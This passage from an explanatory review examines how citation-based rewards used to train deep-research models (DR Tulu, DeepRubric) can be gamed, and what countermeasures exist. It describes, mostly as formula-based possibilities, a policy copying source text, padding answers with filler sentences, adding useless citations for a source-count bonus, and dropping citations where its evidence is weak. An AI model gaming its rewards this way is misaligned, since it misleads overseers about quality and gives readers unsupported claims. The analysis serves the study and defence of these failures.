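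Zhu and colleagues' instructions for DeepRubric's judge come close to requiring copied text. For the top grade, they describe the matching parts of the statement and snippet as "almost identical". If a snippet reads "the bridge opened to traffic in May 1932", a policy could meet this description by repeating those words, while "drivers first crossed the bridge in the spring of 1932" might get only partial credit. GopherCite's Red Bull answer would also meet the description, since it takes "wings" from the slogan.

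If the judge gave only partial credit to every paraphrase, an answer made entirely of paraphrases would lose 0.04 of a total reward of 1. GRPO can magnify this small difference. If four answers in a group copy, four paraphrase, and their rewards are otherwise equal, the copies get an $A_i$ of 1 and the paraphrases −1. In practice the answers also differ in other ways, which weakens the effect. Zhu and colleagues' main results don't include a measure of copying, so it is unclear whether the wording had this effect.

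Developers sometimes want models to copy. *Copying Is Not Grounding* mentions a 2026 method that trains models to copy more so that they invent less. A copied sentence is also easy for a reader to check. Copying becomes a problem when the copied text doesn't answer the question, as with GopherCite's reply about strawberry seeds.

A policy can also raise its average with claims that are hard to get wrong. *Copying Is Not Grounding* cites earlier evidence that trivially true claims inflate factuality scores. DR Tulu's and DeepRubric's rewards both give a full score of 1 to an uncited sentence that needs no citation. The four-statement answer about the bridge averages 0.5 if the judge decides that its last statement needs a citation. If the software counts each sentence separately, adding four sentences such as "The next point concerns the trams" would raise the average to 0.75 and add 0.15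 to the citation reward. This follows from the formula and is not a documented case.

Extra citations can also raise the citation reward, because DeepRubric gives a bonus for the number of sources. Going from three sources to six adds 0.04, while finding full support for one unsupported claim in an answer with 30 claims adds only 0.02. Three useless sources therefore add as much as two newly supported claims, provided the policy cites those sources where they don't change the judge's other verdicts.

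When its evidence for a claim is poor, the policy can score higher by leaving the citation out. Suppose a certain kind of claim needs a citation, but the judge marks it as needing one only 60% of the time. Under DR Tulu's formula, the claim scores an average of 0.4 without a citation and 0 with an irrelevant source.

Models sometimes leave out citations without any such training. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) presents FullCite, a framework in which a model follows each claim with a document's identifier and a verbatim quote. When only the prompt asked for this format, the two models tested tended to answer yes-or-no questions directly, without citing a document. On biomedical yes-or-no questions, the prompt-only version scored 81.8% for correctness (macro-F1), compared with 69.5% when software matched imperfect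 quotes to the source afterwards and 63.9% when software enforced the format and exact wording as the model wrote.

Yeginbergen and colleagues attribute the higher score to the missing citations. This can't be the whole explanation, because a version with no citations scored only 38.6%. The stricter versions refused to answer after three failed retries, which may also have lowered their scores. Still, a reward for correct answers alone would have favoured the version that cited least.

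### Countermeasures

Developers can try to close each loophole as they find it. DeepRubric's format score penalizes cited text that has fewer than four words or 18 characters. This catches some empty claims, but it also penalizes the informative phrase "opened in 1932" and lets "the bridge is a kind of bridge" pass. *Copying Is Not Grounding* uses a vacuity test, which treats a sentence as adding nothing new if the question alone is enough to establish it. This should remove "the bridge is a kind of bridge", but not a supported fact that the answer repeats five times.

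The paper also reports that common defences only move the exploitation elsewhere. For example, if developers penalize word-for-word copying, a policy could evade the penalty by changing one word in each sentence. The paper proposes "authored-sentence credit", which gives credit for sentences the model wrote itself.

DR Tulu's changing rubric is a more general defence because it can adapt to new ways of gaming the reward. Shao and colleagues say it can suppress copying, but the effect they measured was on irrelevant Python code, which appeared in some answers when they trained a model on a single request for a survey paper. The changing rubric gained criteria against code, and such answers became less common than in a run with a fixed rubric. Code in a survey paper is easy to notice, but the model that writes the rubric might also miss an unsupported claim that the citation judge accepts.

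The KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from its starting point, offers little protection here because the penalties in use are very weak. DR Tulu, where Shao and colleagues used the penalty to stabilize training, had a coefficient of 0.001, and DeepRubric's was 0. In the usual formula, a coefficient of 0.001 subtracts only 0.007 from an answer's reward when the answer becomes a thousand times as likely. *Copying Is Not Grounding* cites a 2024 result that the penalty doesn't prevent reward hacking when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough. That result doesn't apply directly to citation rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 and so can't have extremely large errors.

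Evaluating the policy with a different judge can reveal some exploitation. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward did not necessarily do best on benchmarks, although reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a single run. They suggest, as one explanation, that a policy may learn the preferences of the judge used in training. A second judge helps only if it doesn't share those preferences, and in the TREC comparison two language models agreed with each other much more than with people.

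Developers can also plant errors and check whether the reward detects them, as Zhu and colleagues did with 750 altered reports. Even DeepRubric's document-based rubrics missed 46 of them. The researchers' software chose which names, dates and negations to alter, but a policy in training can make errors that nobody thought to plant.

A benchmark can avoid the judge's errors if its developers know in advance which documents an answer needs. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) built a benchmark that counts how many of the needed documents a model cites, using only questions the model answered correctly. They avoided automated judges because, according to earlier work they cite, the accuracy of such judges can fall to about 50% in complex cases.

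Some questions can't be answered from a single document. To show when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, an answer must cite one document that says Kinshasa is the capital and another that reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. On one set of questions that each need a single document, Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu and DeepRubric started from, cited the right document 98.6% of the time. On questions that need a chain of two to four, it cited only 68.0% of the documents needed. GPT-5.2 scored 100% and 87.0%. Both models did worse on claims that depend on several documents, for which automated judges also seem least reliable.

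The most direct check is for people to read a sample of the claims the judge has accepted. In the example at the start of this section, about 13% of the accepted claims in the first answer were unsupported before the policy found the judge's weakness, and about 37% were unsupported afterwards. A sample of 100 would normally be enough to show such a large change.

### What each judge measures

Human raters and automated judges differ in which qualities of an answer they consider and in how many errors they make. The last column below covers DR Tulu and DeepRubric, which combine a citation reward with a rubric.

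| Criterion | WebGPT's raters | GopherCite's raters | Automated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support of each claim | Yes, but only the overall verdict entered training | One verdict on the whole answer | Yes |
| Source reliability | Yes | Hardly, as they saw only a title and a quote | Not in the citation reward |
| Selective quotation | No | No | Only if the rubric asks for the missing evidence |
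| Usefulness | Yes | Yes, through plausibility and preference | Through the rubric |
| Coherence | Yes | Partly, through a preference for natural English | Partly, through the rubric |
| Truth | No | Only when they knew a claim was false | Only for facts in the rubric |
| Citation faithfulness | No | No | No |

The loss of source reliability began with GopherCite, before the judging was automated. DeepRubric dealt with it during training by letting the policy search only a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers. On the benchmarks, the policy searched the live web, although its citation reward had never distinguished reliable websites from unreliable ones. DR Tulu's citation reward doesn't check whether sources are reliable either, but the model may have learned something about this by imitation, because the prompt for its GPT-5 training examples asked for authoritative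 sources such as peer-reviewed papers.

No judge in the table could reliably detect selective quotation. In the sleep supplement example, the citation judge would receive only the one favourable study and give full marks. DR Tulu's changing rubric could help, because the model that writes it receives all eight answers and their search results. That model can add a criterion that mentions the nine unfavourable studies, but only if at least one of the eight searches found them. Shao and colleagues list selective citation and biased synthesis among the risks of such systems.

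A model's choice of evidence can also be skewed for reasons unrelated to persuasion. In Yeginbergen and colleagues' tests on biomedical questions, 81.8% of the citations pointed to the first two of the five documents supplied. A judge that checks each claim against its citation would not detect this skew.

WebGPT did not ask its raters to judge whether answers were true, and GopherCite's tests on common misconceptions had shown that an answer can be supported by its source and still be false. Rubrics add a limited check on truth, since a criterion can state a fact that the answer must contain, but that fact may be wrong or outdated if the document it came from is. For example, half of DeepRubric's source material is a 2018 encyclopedia, so its rubrics could reward an answer for naming an office-holder who left in 2019. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data may not cover rapidly changing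 information well.

Citation faithfulness, which Wallat and colleagues consider necessary for trustworthy citations, is missing from every column, because all of these judges look only at the finished answer and its evidence. Buchmann and Gurevych call support corroborative attribution and contrast it with contributive attribution, which estimates how parts of the input affected the output. A common way to measure the latter is to remove a document $d$ from the input $D$ and see how much less likely the statement $s$ becomes:

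$$\Delta = \log P(s \mid q, D) - \log P(s \mid q, D \setminus \{d\}),$$

where $q$ is the question. If the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.8 with the page and 0.1 without it, $\Delta$ is about 2.1, and the page mattered. If the probability stays at 0.8, $\Delta$ is 0.

Developers could in principle turn $\Delta$ into a reward, but each removed document would require another run through the model. If two pages give the same date, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model processed both. A model that can produce the date without the documents would also earn less reward, although its citation would be just as useful to a reader who wants to check the date.

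### What automation gained

The clearest gain is a separate score for support, which in WebGPT was only part of an overall verdict. Developers can also use an automated judge to see which claims failed and on what evidence, but the policy doesn't always receive that detail. In DR Tulu and DeepRubric, software averages the verdicts, and GRPO uses one total reward per answer. The fine-grained rewards that Huang and colleagues used in 2024 keep more of the detail.

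Automation also allows far more judgments. Zhu and colleagues scored 71,680 answers during training and estimate that their whole project cost about \$1,700, including data and computing. WebGPT's comparisons alone would have cost about \$90,000 at the \$25 an hour assumed earlier.

For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked 20 complete records of research systems' runs, each with about 155 actions and 286 claims. One pass through them took 25 to 50 hours. At that rate, checking as many answers as DeepRubric generated in training would take roughly 90,000 to 180,000 hours, though its answers were probably shorter.

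A third advantage is that developers can change the standard and reapply it. To test how much their document-based rubrics mattered, Zhu and colleagues kept the training questions and replaced only the rubrics. The average benchmark score was 67.1 with the full method, 64.8 with rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone, and 63.3 with rubrics based on a search. With human raters, each version would have needed new instructions and a new set of ratings.

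A judgment is also easier to repeat when the judge is a fixed model with published weights, as DeepRubric's was. A person may become tired or change their mind, and a company can withdraw a commercial model. But a fixed judge gives comparable results only if the evidence stays the same. *L-MARS* (2025), which describes a system for answering legal questions, compares a Gemini judge with a person who checked 65 claims without seeing the judge's labels. The person could not open 15 of the 20 links that the judge had opened. Of the 15 links that the person could open, the judge had labelled 10 as unreachable. The paper suggests that the two used different network connections and slightly different definitions, and that some pages had changed in between. DR Tulu avoids the problem by storing the snippets it cites.

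### Do rubrics restore the wider judgment?

Supporters of automated rewards can reply that the citation reward was never meant to be used alone. A rubric can cover anything a rater might have considered, including usefulness, balance and coherence. The evidence suggests that rubrics work better for some qualities than for others.

Rewarding a model for broad qualities barely improved its average score. Shao and colleagues trained one model with a single general rubric that asked for comprehensiveness, thorough discussion, few factual errors and coherence, which is close to what WebGPT's raters weighed. After 500 steps, the model's average score on four benchmarks had risen only from 54.7 to 54.8, and its scores on three of them had fallen. Rubrics that a model wrote for each question raised the average to 55.6 when they were written without a search and 56.7 when they were written with one.

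The specific rubrics may work better because they contain facts that the judge can check for. A vague paragraph can easily satisfy "The response should discuss benchmarks," but not a criterion that names two particular benchmarks. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of the search-based criteria made such specific claims, compared with 22% of those written without a search and none of the general ones. Search-based rubrics did better than rubrics written without a search in DR Tulu's experiment but worse in DeepRubric's. A search may help only when it finds documents with the information needed to answer the question.

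Rubrics can also address the quality of evidence, at least in evaluation. Shao and colleagues worked with medical experts to prepare 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. GPT-4.1 scored each answer on whether it stated the facts the experts had agreed on, cited the requested kind of evidence, and explained how its sources related to each other. These criteria come closer to an expert's judgment than a check of single claims does. The instructions for checking support were more lenient. When only a source's title was available, the judge was to count the source as supporting if the title suggested that the paper was probably relevant.

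It is less clear that rubrics capture how useful people find an answer. DeepRubric has about seven criteria per question, of which 58% are factual and the rest concern reasoning, such as comparing or combining findings. Neither the questions nor the criteria come from users. The benchmark scores above also depend on language models as judges, although people wrote or checked the benchmarks' criteria. The judge that Hwang and colleagues tested predicted an expert's preferences nearly as well as another expert's choices did, but experts often disagreed with each other.

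### Why people still check citations

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still used human checks, mostly on small samples and mostly to test automated judgments or finished systems. In a paper by Yeginbergen and colleagues, two of the authors rated 50 examples on the same five-point scale as GPT-5.4. Most disagreements, whether between the two raters or between the raters and the model, were between neighbouring scores such as 1 and 2. The team therefore merged the five scores into three categories, which was practical but also hides small differences in strictness.

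*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* used human annotators for parts of the evaluation that had no objective benchmark. They read each system's whole record and the web pages, then checked the record step by step. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.83, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They were specialists in language processing with fact-checking experience, so ordinary raters might agree less.

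Newer systems also make checking more complicated. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a kind of system in which a planner divides up the work, several researcher models write one-page notes, and another model writes the report from them. The paper has annotators check whether a sentence in the report agrees with these notes and other internal documents and cites them correctly. This helps to locate the mistake. If a researcher model misread a web page and the writer model repeated its note accurately, the mistake came from the researcher model, but the reader still gets a false citation. A judge that compares the report only with the notes would miss the mistake.

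A more basic failure is citing a source that doesn't exist. WebGPT, GopherCite and DR Tulu all had safeguards against this, but not every commercial system does. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks for research systems check whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the cited web address exists. The paper also shows how much results depend on the test. In one evaluation it summarizes, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another, based on 100 tasks from Perplexity users, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

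Better records would make human checks faster. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research systems should link every key claim to specific evidence, record how the evidence supports it, and show contradictions between sources. It is a position paper and doesn't measure how much time this would save. The annotators for *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* already needed only 10 to 20 seconds per item. At that pace, a person would need about half an hour to read 100 claims that a judge had accepted, which is enough claims to reveal the large change in the earlier example.
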